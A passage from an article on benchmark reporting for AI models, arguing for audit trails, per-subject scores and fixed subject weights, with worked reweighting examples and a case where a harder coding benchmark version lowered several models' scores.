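Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for instance, gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how the company had checked them. Outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from many kinds of work or from one.

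OpenAI didn't publish a label for each task in the audit of SWE-bench Pro, so other researchers can't calculate scores on only the sound tasks or check whether the broken ones cluster in certain repositories.

To account for domain mix, the trail would also have to include the number of items in each subdomain and the model's score there. Readers could then correct the second score for any change in the mix. In the earlier example, deleting questions with wrong keys put model A ahead. Reweighting the remaining maths and biology questions to equal shares gives both models 70%, the same result as repairing the keys.

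Reviewing hundreds of tasks for an audit trail takes a lot of expert time, and publishing a list of the unstated details that the tests require could help later models pass them. Builders could keep some tasks private to limit this risk. A company with a private benchmark could publish its subject counts and scores without revealing any questions, so secrecy is a weak reason for omitting them.

### Tracking progress with a fixed mix

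People who follow progress over time can reasonably prefer a fixed mix, even an arbitrary one. It is simple, nobody can adjust it to favour a new model, and a rise in the score can't come from a change in the subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also describes overall scores as vital for tracking progress at a high level. Builders can report the score from a fixed mix and publish a profile of scores by subject next to it.

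Fixed target weights can also let a series of scores continue when the test items change. In the earlier example, model A scored 80% on a test with a 60/20/20 subject mix, and its successor scored 79% on a new version with equal shares. Weighting the successor's subject scores 60/20/20 gives 85%, a gain of five points instead of a loss of one.

This works only if the new items in each subject are about as hard as the old ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws coding tasks from more repositories than version 1.1 and adds categories such as security patches, to match real work more closely. Its grading is also stricter, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 dropped from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to last among the six models compared. Reweighting can't separate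 the effect of the new mix from that of the harder tasks. Cognition published scores for the same models on both versions, so readers can see that the drop doesn't mean the models got worse.
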